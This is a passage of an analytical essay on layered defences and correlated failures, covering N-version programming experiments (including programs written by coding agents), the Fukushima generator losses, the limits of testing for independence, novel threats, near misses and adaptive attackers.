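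Some programs were useless as backups for others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too, so adding it as a backup would have prevented none of those failures. But of the 90 possible pairs of a Virginia program and an Irvine program that each failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same input.

A majority vote among three programs works only if at least two are right, while a layered defence works if any one layer does. The published counts also show how the programs would have performed as layers. The following figures are averages over all possible groups of each size.

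| Programs used as layers | Inputs that beat them all, per million | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.00000006 |

Multiplying the programs' failure rates, which assumes independence, underestimates the chance that all of them fail on the same input by a factor of 36 for two programs, 7,000 for three and 1.6 million for four. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on 8.5% of the inputs on which two others had failed.

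Even so, a third and a fourth program each stopped more than 90% of what reached them, with no sign of the floor that the beta-factor model would predict. If Sandberg's price of 1/P applied to these programs, three of them used as layers would cost about 1/200 as much as a single program as reliable as the three together.

### What the programs had in common

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one of these, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so they gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

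Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program also failed on each of those 37 inputs.

The same mistake can therefore make programs fail on mostly different inputs. Some of the joint failures came from different mistakes, in unrelated parts of the programs. This puzzled the researchers until they realised that certain inputs were hard to handle whatever approach a programmer took. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had given the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had included this variation in difficulty in their model a year earlier.

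### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. They called the experiment's methods casual and its acceptance tests inadequate. They also argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity and that the programmers had no strict rules for communication. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. A UCLA experiment with six programs seemed to support this, since the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

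In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that testing independence means checking whether programs fail on the same inputs, not counting identical faults. They could find no evidence that the UCLA team had done this. Their own programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart, at two universities, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both.

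They also argued that the complaint about diversity applied more to the UCLA experiment. Their own specification was six pages long because it left out how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and included detailed algorithms, which gave its programmers less room to differ.

The most persuasive evidence in the reply is that another experiment got the same result. A NASA-led group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs written by a method closely related to the one UCLA preferred. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

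The reply is less convincing on whether the effect would be as large in industry. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result depended on the problem they chose. They doubted that professionals would do better, and pointed out that a participant with more than ten years' experience had made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with none.

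### One good program or several ordinary ones

In their reply, Knight and Leveson noted that only one university experiment had tried to find out whether the money for several programs would be better spent on other techniques, such as more sophisticated testing. Les Hatton took up a similar question in a 1997 article in *IEEE Software*, "N-version design versus one good version". He accepted that programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but argued that three ordinary programs with a majority vote would still beat the best single program anyone could write.

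Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from Knight and Leveson's data that the average program failed 698 times per million inputs and the average trio of programs 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

This settles the matter in favour of three programs only if one very good program is less than 19 times better than an ordinary one, as Hatton believed. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, a 2014 survey, summarises his case as resting especially on "our inability to make a really good version". He also expected the advantage of three programs to grow as the individual programs improved.

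Littlewood and colleagues dispute the second assumption. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set one at a time, and recalculated the benefit of voting. It fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen, which broadly fits Hatton's expectation.

The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Researchers had tested them under six sets of conditions. In the four where the average program failed less than once in 2,000 inputs, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 5. In the two where programs failed more often, the factors were 12 and 64. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the trend can go either way and that it is very difficult to predict which way it will go.

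Under Sandberg's cost function, a program with failure probability P costs 1/P, so if a fixed budget is split equally among three programs, each fails three times as often as a single program would have. Voting is then worthwhile only if it reduces failures by more than a factor of three. The 19-fold improvement is well above that threshold. Five of the six NASA results also exceed it, three of them narrowly, but the lowest, at 2.1, does not.

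If reliability is harder to achieve than Sandberg assumed, voting doesn't have to improve it as much to be worthwhile. Testing time for the military command and control program described earlier rose roughly as 1/P^1.9, and at that rate an improvement by a factor of 1.8 is enough. Hatton's case is therefore strongest where improving a single program has become very expensive. But *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha considered the same choice in 2001, with limited time and money, and found that one reliable program is almost always better.

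The evidence also suggests that adding a second program reduces failures on average. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second program masked about 70% of the failures of the first. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, cite a programming competition with many thousands of entrants and Knight and Leveson's data, and conclude that diverse systems typically reduce failures by a factor of ten to a hundred.

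But a buyer gets one particular group of programs, not the average. Some of Knight and Leveson's trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Any of the six programs that never failed would have been an excellent purchase, but nobody knew in advance which six they were. Commissioning several programs is partly insurance against getting a bad one.

Keeping the teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing believed that separation would restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which it considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Those mistakes end up in every version, however independently the programmers work.

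### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program very cheap, so their cost matters much less than it did to Hatton. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment using the original specification. It combines five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

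Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million tests. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems. Many programs written in different programming languages also failed on identical inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The students had made geometry mistakes too. The agents may also have learned the same errors, because their models have overlapping training data.

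A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, slightly less than the threefold reduction that Sandberg's price would require. Even this overstates the protection against shared mistakes, because one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, with 10,469, while the other 47 averaged 173. Voting is very good at overruling one bad program (the worst trio failed only 419 times) but does little about an error that many programs share.

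The experiment also gives some support for buying one good version. None of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a buyer who had chosen any of them would have gained nothing from voting. However, the 200 acceptance tests could not distinguish these programs from the ones with hidden faults.

Changing one layer can change how much its failures overlap with those of the others. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to separate ordinary network traffic from attacks, then trained it on more data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. If a second layer had been weak on those same cases, the more accurate network could have made the pair less safe. The researchers did not observe this, but they had no evidence to rule it out.

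### Thirteen generators and one flood

Independence might seem more plausible for physical parts, because they wear out at different times. Butler and Finelli think it is a reasonable assumption for electronic components that have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from the environment. Enough shielding is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee.

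The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. One was out of service for maintenance on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The other 12 started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, and 11 of the 12 stopped supplying power. The operator had expected a tsunami there to reach no more than about six metres.

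The surviving generator was cooled by air, while most of the others needed seawater pumps. Diversity in cooling did not help where the same flood could reach the electrical equipment. Two other air-cooled generators were also running that day, and the water left them largely intact but flooded the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The surviving generator kept reactors 5 and 6 supplied with power, while the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

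Suppose each generator had a 1% chance of failing when needed. If failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly 11 out of 12 would be about one in 10^21. With a β of 5%, the chance of a common cause disabling all of them is one in 2,000, however many generators there are.

That value of β is realistic for diesel generators. In the 1980s Fleming and colleagues estimated β from the operating records of American reactors. Their estimates were about 5% for emergency diesel generators and nearly 20% for the circuit breakers that shut a reactor down. The average across the types of equipment they studied was about 10%, the same as in the earlier example of Sandberg's layers.

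Engineers can measure β for such equipment because it fails fairly often and many plants keep records. The estimates mostly reflect ordinary causes, such as poor maintenance or a common design flaw. They are little help in judging the risk from a flood that might come once in a thousand years, and Fukushima's operator could not have learned of that danger from its generators' test results.

### Why testing can't establish independence

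Butler and Finelli show how easily testers could be misled. Suppose two versions of a program each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If their failures were independent, they would fail together at a rate of about 10^-10 per hour. Suppose they actually fail together at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a thousand times as often.

A century of testing is about 877,000 hours. In that time, each version would fail about nine times, but the expected number of joint failures is 0.09, so there is a 92% chance of seeing none. Testers who saw none could easily conclude that the two versions were independent. On average, the first joint failure would occur after more than 1,100 years.

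When versions are less reliable, engineers can wrongly conclude after a shorter test that they fail independently. If each version fails at a rate of 10^-4 per hour and the two fail together at 10^-5 per hour, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, even though the pair fails about a thousand times more often than it would if the failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson could refute independence, but no similar experiment can confirm it at high reliability. Their programs failed often enough to produce 1,255 joint failures in a million tests. If a system is meant to fail only once in a billion hours, joint failures that defeat it must be at least that rare, and measuring their rate takes as long as testing the whole system. Results from less reliable programs have to be extrapolated to such a system, and nothing in the data shows that this is safe.

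Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs three versions of a program once a second and takes a majority vote. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Anyone using a formula to predict joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure would have to check the formula. Butler and Finelli point out that checking it would mean testing many different sets of programs, each for more than 100,000 years. The argument for the two shutdown systems at Sizewell B avoids this difficulty only by replacing the claim of independence with the claim that the simpler system may have no design faults. Support for that claim has to come mainly from examining the design.

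The same problem applies to Sandberg's ten layers. The 29 failure-free trials per layer calculated earlier can certify each layer but cannot establish that the layers fail independently, because testing one layer at a time does not show whether they fail together. Testing them jointly would reveal a large shared weakness, such as one that defeats all ten layers once in 100 threats, but not one that defeats them once in a billion.

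Some regulators therefore limit the reliability a designer may claim. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises that the claim for a safety system built from redundant or diverse parts should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, because the parts may fail from a common cause. For complicated or novel systems the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. The computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B had a target of one in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that the inspectors accepted one in 1,000 after a study found that the plant's risk would still be tolerable at that rate.

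Aviation authorities demand far greater reliability, usually no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. But certification of Airbus's aircraft did not rely on their diverse software, which was only an extra reason for confidence.

If Sandberg's ten layers counted as one safety system under the British limit, their designer could claim one failure in 100,000 at best. In Sandberg's calculation, five layers reach that figure and cost 50, compared with 100,000 for an equally reliable single defence. Layering would still be 2,000 times cheaper, but the other five layers would add nothing to the reliability the designer could claim.

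## Threats that no layer was designed for

Testers can measure a layer's failure rate only against threats that somebody has thought of. Sandberg saw novel threats as another reason to build layers, because a single strong defence might have a vulnerability or "simply not be designed to handle new threats". Sandberg had already dismissed missile defence as useless against anthrax or a nuclear bomb in a suitcase. Newstrom favoured layers for the same reason, but Atkins objected that against designed pathogens the layers would have to be ready before the first attack.

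### The layers on offer in 2002

When Atkins asked what the layers would be, Bradbury listed vaccination, antitoxins for known toxins, isolation, travel restrictions and a rapid response to new pathogens. He suggested defending against nuclear weapons with iodine tablets, shelters, emergency crews and stockpiles of people's own stem cells to restore their bone marrow after radiation.

The nuclear measures reduce deaths after a bomb goes off, but none of them prevents the explosion, so they don't count as layers against it. They therefore don't answer Atkins's question, which was how to bring the risk near zero. The biological list is better, but vaccines and antitoxins work only against agents that somebody has already studied. Against a new pathogen, only isolation, travel restrictions and the rapid response remain.

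*Bioterrorist attacks* (Bradbury, 2002) had outlined this response the day before. Laboratories would isolate the pathogen, sequence its DNA and look for the gene that makes its toxin. Everyone in the country who understood molecular modelling would then work on an antitoxin, and every fermentation plant, including breweries, would produce it. Bradbury allowed three days for finding the gene and hoped to keep each of four further steps, from design to delivery, close to one day. If those four steps took three days each, the antitoxin would arrive after 15 days, and in Atkins's scenario vast numbers of people would be dead by about then.

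Sandberg thought the plan was useful but far too optimistic about speed. In one outbreak, authorities had taken quite a while to identify even a known parasite, and an antitoxin designed on a computer would still need testing. Searching for toxin genes might also miss a pathogen like the mousepox virus that Australian researchers had made much more dangerous by adding a natural immune-system gene. The plan was meant for unknown pathogens, but Bradbury had assumed that any likely one would contain DNA. Influenza and Ebola viruses carry RNA instead, though this gap was easy to close because laboratories can sequence RNA as well.

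Yudkowsky wanted to see the system work against anthrax, smallpox or AIDS before relying on it. Bradbury answered that a full test would require the government to pay universities and companies to stop their normal work for a week or two. The Covid-19 pandemic later tested a similar idea. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. As Sandberg had predicted, testing was the slow part. Western regulators did not authorise any vaccine until December, after months of trials.

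In another debate on the list, Newstrom denied that airport security had failed on 11 September 2001. Screeners had kept guns off the planes, so the hijackers used box-cutters, which the rules allowed. A layer can therefore have a good record and still do nothing against the next attack. Airlines had also trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, who in the past had usually wanted to land and negotiate. Both precautions were based on the same outdated idea of a hijacking.

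Newstrom's remedy was to change the rules. Atkins replied that defences against new technologies usually take "a long evolutionary period of mistakes" to get right, which is unacceptable when one mistake could end humanity. Bradbury suggested that clever people should think up attacks before terrorists do. Newstrom, who tested security for a living, agreed, and described locked computer rooms that an intruder could enter by lifting the ceiling tiles and climbing over the wall. Thinking up attacks in advance turns some novel threats into known ones. But Newstrom's examples were old tricks that designers had overlooked, and it is harder to imagine an attack that depends on undiscovered biology.

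### When one threat in a hundred is new

Suppose 1% of threats are novel and each layer still has a 30% chance of stopping one. Ten independent layers all fail against a novel threat with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so novel threats that get through make up 1% × 2.8% = 0.028% of all threats. For a single defence with the same 30% chance, the figure is 1% × 70% = 0.7%. In both designs, known threats add almost nothing to the total that gets through.

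| Assumption | P with ten layers | P with a single defence |
|---|---|---|
| No threats are novel | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% are novel, and each barrier stops 30% of those | 0.028% | 0.7% |
| 1% are novel, and no barrier stops any of those | 1% | 1% |

In the second case the layers are 25 times safer than the single defence, but they fail 2.8 million times as often as Sandberg calculated. It would take 52 layers to bring the failure rate back to one in 10 billion. In the third case neither design can let through less than 1% of all threats, but layers get close to that limit more cheaply. Three layers cost 30 and let through 1.1%, while an equally good single defence costs 1,000. Novel threats are therefore more certain to undermine the calculated reliability than the case for layers.

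Tests would barely reveal the problem, even if testers could include novel threats in the right proportion. In the second case each layer fails against 10.6% of all threats instead of 10%, and 0.106^10 is still only about 2 in 10 billion. As in the difficulty model, the average hides a small group of threats that are hard for every layer.

The second case may overstate the benefit of layers, because it assumes they have ten independent chances to stop a novel threat. If nobody thought of a threat when designing the first layer, probably nobody thought of it when designing the other nine. If the ten layers always stop or miss such a threat together, they do no better than the single defence.

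It may also be unfair to the single defence, which might handle surprises better than an ordinary layer. If it stopped more than 97.2% of novel threats, it would beat all ten layers combined. Atkins could hope for this from a superintelligence, which might work out a new defence during an attack. But Sandberg's "super defense" could also be a force field, which can't adapt.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

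Six years later, Sandberg helped to write a paper that casts doubt on figures like his own one in 10 billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

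Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster, P(X|A), at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if it were, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

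An error rate of one in a thousand is low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

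The smaller a calculated risk is, the less it contributes to the total risk, which also includes the chance that the calculation is wrong and a disaster follows. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If the argument behind that figure had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and a disaster would then have a one-in-a-billion chance, the risk would still be 10^-15.

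Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the safety argument for Sandberg's ten layers is wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten fail together 1% of the time, as they do when β is 10%. The layers then fail together about once in 100,000 times, which is 100,000 times the calculated rate. Experiments have found shared failures so often that a 50% chance that the argument is wrong seems more realistic, and that raises the failure rate to 0.5%.

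The weak point of this method is P(X|¬A), which is usually a guess. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as one of the paper's examples shows. Physicists had put the risk that an American collider would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion. Colliders may pose no danger at all, but a defence has a real threat to stop, so a serious flaw in the argument for it is much more likely to end in disaster.

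A defender also has to consider which design is easier to assess correctly. Suppose a single defence has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes it worthless. It then fails at least 10% of the time, however small its calculated failure probability P. If ten layers each have the same 10% chance of being worthless, independently of one another, and otherwise fail 10% of the time, each layer fails 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), but all ten fail together only about 6 times in 100 million.

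The layers lose this advantage if there is also a 10% chance of a flaw that all ten share. For designs of similar quality, a flaw common to all ten should be less likely than a flaw in any particular one. But a single defence simple enough to check completely, like the secondary shutdown system at Sizewell B, could be easier to trust than ten complicated layers.

Arguments can also back each other up, because a second argument lowers the chance of error if it could be right when the first is wrong. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Several theories imply that they would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they were stable and uncharged, any that could consume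 the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) describes two views on adding layers of defence to American nuclear plants. On the "structuralist" view, a plant needs several layers whatever its calculated risk. On the "rationalist" view, layers are added to make up for what the risk analysis omits. For example, analyses of fires at the time ignored smoke damage, so the committee suggested requiring barriers against smoke. By the rationalist reasoning, Sandberg's last five layers may be worth building even if a regulator gives no credit for them, provided that they cover threats missing from the calculation. Neither view gives a reliable way to tell when there are enough layers.

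### Estimating Q when the disaster has never happened

Q cannot be estimated from past disasters, because none have happened. If the disaster would kill everyone, even a long record without one is poor evidence of safety, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave. Engineers instead list the ways a system could fail and combine their probabilities, but this leaves out the failures they have not thought of.

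Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared estimates of this kind with later experience. In 1982 consultants put the chance of losing a space shuttle's crew at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 per flight. A later analysis, informed by the loss of two shuttles, put the risk on the first flight at one in 12. The first full risk study of American reactors, published in 1975, predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had run for a combined total of about 15,000 years and had three such accidents, about four times the predicted rate. Of the three, only Fukushima resulted from a kind of risk the study had covered.

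Benjamin and colleagues conclude that, for new and complex systems, unknown and underestimated risks are typically about four times as large as the known ones, which makes the total risk five times the estimate. If each of Sandberg's ten layers fails five times as often as estimated, or 50% of the time instead of 10%, all ten fail together once in 1,024 times instead of once in 10 billion. A single defence with the same estimated failure rate of 1 in 10 billion would fail only 5 times in 10 billion if it failed five times as often as estimated.

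The factor of five may not apply at such low probabilities, because the data come from rockets and reactors, which fail far more often than once in 10 billion times. If it did apply, this would be a strong argument for the single defence. Benjamin and colleagues expect unknown risks to shrink along with known ones because many safety measures are general. After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, for instance, NASA inspected shuttles in orbit for damage from foam, and the same inspections could find damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues add that a narrow fix doesn't have this effect. With equal budgets, the layers are more reliable even if the factor does apply. For a price of 100, a single defence would fail 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for ten layers.

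The rocket data also provide figures for Atkins's "period of mistakes". The American Atlas rocket failed ten times in its first 19 flights. For the launch systems in the study, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed the cause of each failure.

### Learning from near misses

A defender with several layers can learn some of these lessons without a disaster. When the sixth layer stops a threat, the defender learns that the first five have failed. In the example where each layer stops 30% of novel threats, the first novel threat to get past five layers has an 83% chance of being stopped by one of the other five, which would make it a warning rather than a disaster.

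A single defence that either holds or fails completely gives no such warning, though some single defences show strain, as when water rises almost to the top of a flood wall. Layers also give no warning of a threat that gets through all of them the first time it occurs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for these warnings systematically. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events at American plants by how likely they were to lead to core damage. The NRC counts a faulty condition as a precursor if it raises that probability by at least one in a million. In 2024 the precursors included a leak in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, a condition that lasted 195 days.

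Fifty near misses that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming an accident imply an expected 0.05 accidents, so a regulator can estimate the accident rate before any accident happens. But to calculate each chance, the regulator must know how reliable the remaining layers were once the others had failed. If the regulator wrongly assumes that the layers fail independently, it will underestimate how dangerous the near misses were.

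Chemical plants can sometimes measure directly how often a safety system fails when earlier ones have already failed. *Don't Miss Important Warning Signs*, an editorial in the chemical engineering magazine *CEP*, describes a method that uses alarm records to trace abnormal events through a plant's safety systems and estimate how often each system fails. Since later systems usually act only after earlier ones have failed, the records can be used to estimate their failure rates in those cases.

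Layers can also hide failures. If three of Sandberg's ten layers have broken without anyone noticing, P has risen a thousandfold, to one in 10 million. Favarò and Saleh, in *Towards the development of the Observability-in-Depth Safety Principle for the Nuclear Industry*, describe how close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came to disaster this way. In March 2002 workers found by chance that acid had eaten through almost 17 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining, not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the coolant in.

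At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators didn't know that the emergency pumps were out of service, and their instruments showed a stuck-open valve as closed. They took more than two hours to realise that the reactor was losing coolant. A similar incident had happened at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, but managers at Three Mile Island apparently missed the warning. Favarò and Saleh want operators to be able to see each layer's failure as it happens.

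Even visible near misses may not lead to improvements. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports a warning from the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf that many kinds of near miss go unreported. Woodier, in a thesis on patient safety, found limited evidence that learning from near misses has made other industries safer. Near misses are also scarcest for the threats that worried Atkins most. Nuclear plant operators can learn from many small faults, but the first designed pathogen a country faces could also be the first real test of its layers of defence.

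## Opponents who choose their attack and try again

Sandberg's formula treats attacks as random and assumes that a failed attack does not help the next one. The 2002 debate was about terrorists, who can study a defence before attacking it and try again after a failure. Either ability can make Q^N far too optimistic.

### Choosing the attack

Suppose threats can arrive by road or by sea, no layer guards both routes, and the defender can afford twelve layers that each stop 90% of what reaches them. If only one threat in 1,000 comes by sea, a good division is seven layers on the road and five on the coast. About one threat in 9 million then gets through. But an opponent who knows the arrangement will come by sea and succeed once in 100,000 attempts. Six layers on each route would reduce that to once in a million attempts.

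Against an opponent, then, P is the highest failure probability among the attacks the opponent can mount, not the average over past threats. In the earlier example of easy and hard threats, this raises P for ten layers from 0.039 to 0.39. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) designs for this worst case by dividing resources to maximise the lowest detection probability an adaptive smuggler can achieve. It offers no practical method for more than two layers.

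A strong enough opponent may have an attack that beats every layer. Oscar Delaney, who posts as OscarD, argues that no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state that has zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Delaney would prefer one highly secure layer, and adds that every extra component gives an attacker something else to exploit.

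For such an opponent Q is 1, and so is Q^N. If 5% of attackers are this strong, Sandberg's ten layers let through about 5% of attacks. A single defence at the same price of 100 lets through 1%, but only if strong attackers find it no easier to beat than weak ones do. That is a strong assumption, because a barrier that stops 99% of ordinary intruders may stop no states. Delaney doesn't estimate what a barrier that stops states would cost. He accepts that weak layers can still help if their failures are not strongly correlated. Ten independent layers that each stop a state only 20% of the time would together stop it 89% of the time.

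### Breaking one layer at a time

Q^N also depends on a failed attempt gaining the attacker nothing. If a failure at any layer sends the attacker back to the start, getting past Sandberg's ten layers takes 10 billion attempts on average. But if the attacker can stay past each beaten layer and retry the next one until it is beaten too, each layer takes an average of 1/Q tries, or ten, and the whole defence takes N/Q, or 100.

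The ten layers also cost 100. A single defence at that price fails 1% of the time, so it too takes 100 tries to beat on average. A layer with failure probability Q costs 1/Q and takes an average of 1/Q tries to beat, so the average total number of tries equals the money spent, however the defender divides it, and layering no longer has an advantage.

A lock with four ten-digit dials shows the difference. It has 10,000 combinations, and a thief may have to try them all if the dials are silent. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. A fifth dial would raise the maximum by 90,000 tries for the silent lock and by only ten for the clicking one.

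Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2006 that layered software is like the clicking lock. Any program, including a security program, can contain a bug, and breaking one layer exposes the next. The attacker's effort therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, not exponentially. Attackers can also buy a copy of the system and work on each layer in private, a danger that Paul Karger and Roger Schell described more than thirty years earlier. After enough practice, they may get through every layer on the first real attempt.

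Bellovin wanted systems in which the effort of breaking two layers is the product of the effort of breaking each, and considered two ways to build them. One is to randomise part of each copy of a program, for example where it keeps its data in memory, so that an attack that works on one copy fails on another. But the attacker can switch to a method that doesn't depend on the memory layout. The other is to detect intrusions and repair each broken layer, so that the attacker has to break it again. The repair has to finish before the attacker gets through the next layer, and research on such software was at a very early stage. Bellovin concluded that nobody could yet measure the strength of a software defence the way engineers rate a safe. In his view each layer's strength was close to zero, so adding layers didn't help.

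His argument is strongest where the attacker can practise unobserved. It is weaker where a layer depends on a secret, such as the combination of a lock. An attacker who buys the same kind of lock can't learn the defender's combination from it, and has to experiment on the real defence, where somebody may notice.

### What an alarm is worth

Let d be the probability that the defender catches an attacker after a failed try, and suppose that this ends the attack. Let s be the attacker's chance of eventually passing a layer. The attacker passes at once with probability Q. With probability (1 − Q)(1 − d), the try fails but nobody notices, and the attacker's chance is s again. Therefore

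s = Q + (1 − Q)(1 − d)s, which gives s = Q / (Q + (1 − Q)d).

The chance of passing all N layers is s^N. The table below compares Sandberg's ten layers with a single defence that also costs 100 and has an equally good alarm.

| Chance of catching a failed try | P with ten layers | P with a single defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| 50% | 4 in 100 million | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.16% | 9.2% |
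| 1% | 42% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Layering regains most of its advantage if an alarm catches half of all failed tries, but ten layers are hardly better than the single defence if the alarm catches 1%.

A larger budget makes even the weak alarm useful. If d is 1%, the cheapest way to reach one failure in 10 billion is to build about 171 layers, at a total cost of about 2,600. A single defence with the same target costs a trillion. Each layer fails on 6.5% of tries, compared with 37% in the cheapest design when every failed try ends the attack. Stronger layers suit a weak alarm because an attacker has to make more tries at each one, which gives the alarm more chances to catch the attack.

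These figures assume that the alarm works independently at each layer. In practice, all ten layers may report to one control room. If that room is out of action 1% of the time, an attacker who arrives at a random moment succeeds at least 1% of the time, and a clever attacker will disable it first. Lohn notes that attackers often act slowly to avoid triggering alerts, though defenders can limit the number of tries by locking accounts.

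Repair can help even if the defender never catches the attacker. Lohn (2019) considers an attacker who breaks layers at a steady rate while the defender finds and repairs them. If the attacker needs one day per layer and the defender needs ten days to find and fix each broken one, the number of broken layers rises to ten and stays there. A defender with more than ten layers can hold out, even though every layer is breakable and takes longer to repair than to break.

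This calculation uses averages, so eleven layers would be a risky choice. If the times vary, the number of broken layers will fluctuate around ten and may well reach eleven. The method also scales badly, since a defender facing 100 such attackers at once needs more than 1,000 layers. Lohn considers this game of "whack-a-mole" untenable for organisations that face many threats.

### Many attackers

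If M independent attacks each have to pass all N layers in one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − Q^N)^M.

When the chance that at least one attack succeeds is small, it is roughly M × Q^N. A million attacks on Sandberg's ten layers have about a one-in-10,000 chance of at least one success, while 10 billion attacks have a 63% chance. To offset a tenfold increase in attacks, the defender needs one more layer, at a cost of 10, whereas the price of a single defence would have to rise tenfold.

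In a 2025 paper on intelligent attackers, Lohn uses this formula to examine how AI might change computer security. A worm or a network of hijacked computers can already make enormous numbers of attempts, but the attempts all use the same technique, so a defence that stops one typically stops them all. AI agents might be inventive enough to make each attempt different, in which case the formula would apply in full. Lohn finds that a few more layers of defence would compensate.

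The paper then considers attackers who learn. Each layer an attacker breaks stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices, removes the attacker and repairs all the layers. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each failed attempt. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5% and repeats this figure in the May 2026 version.

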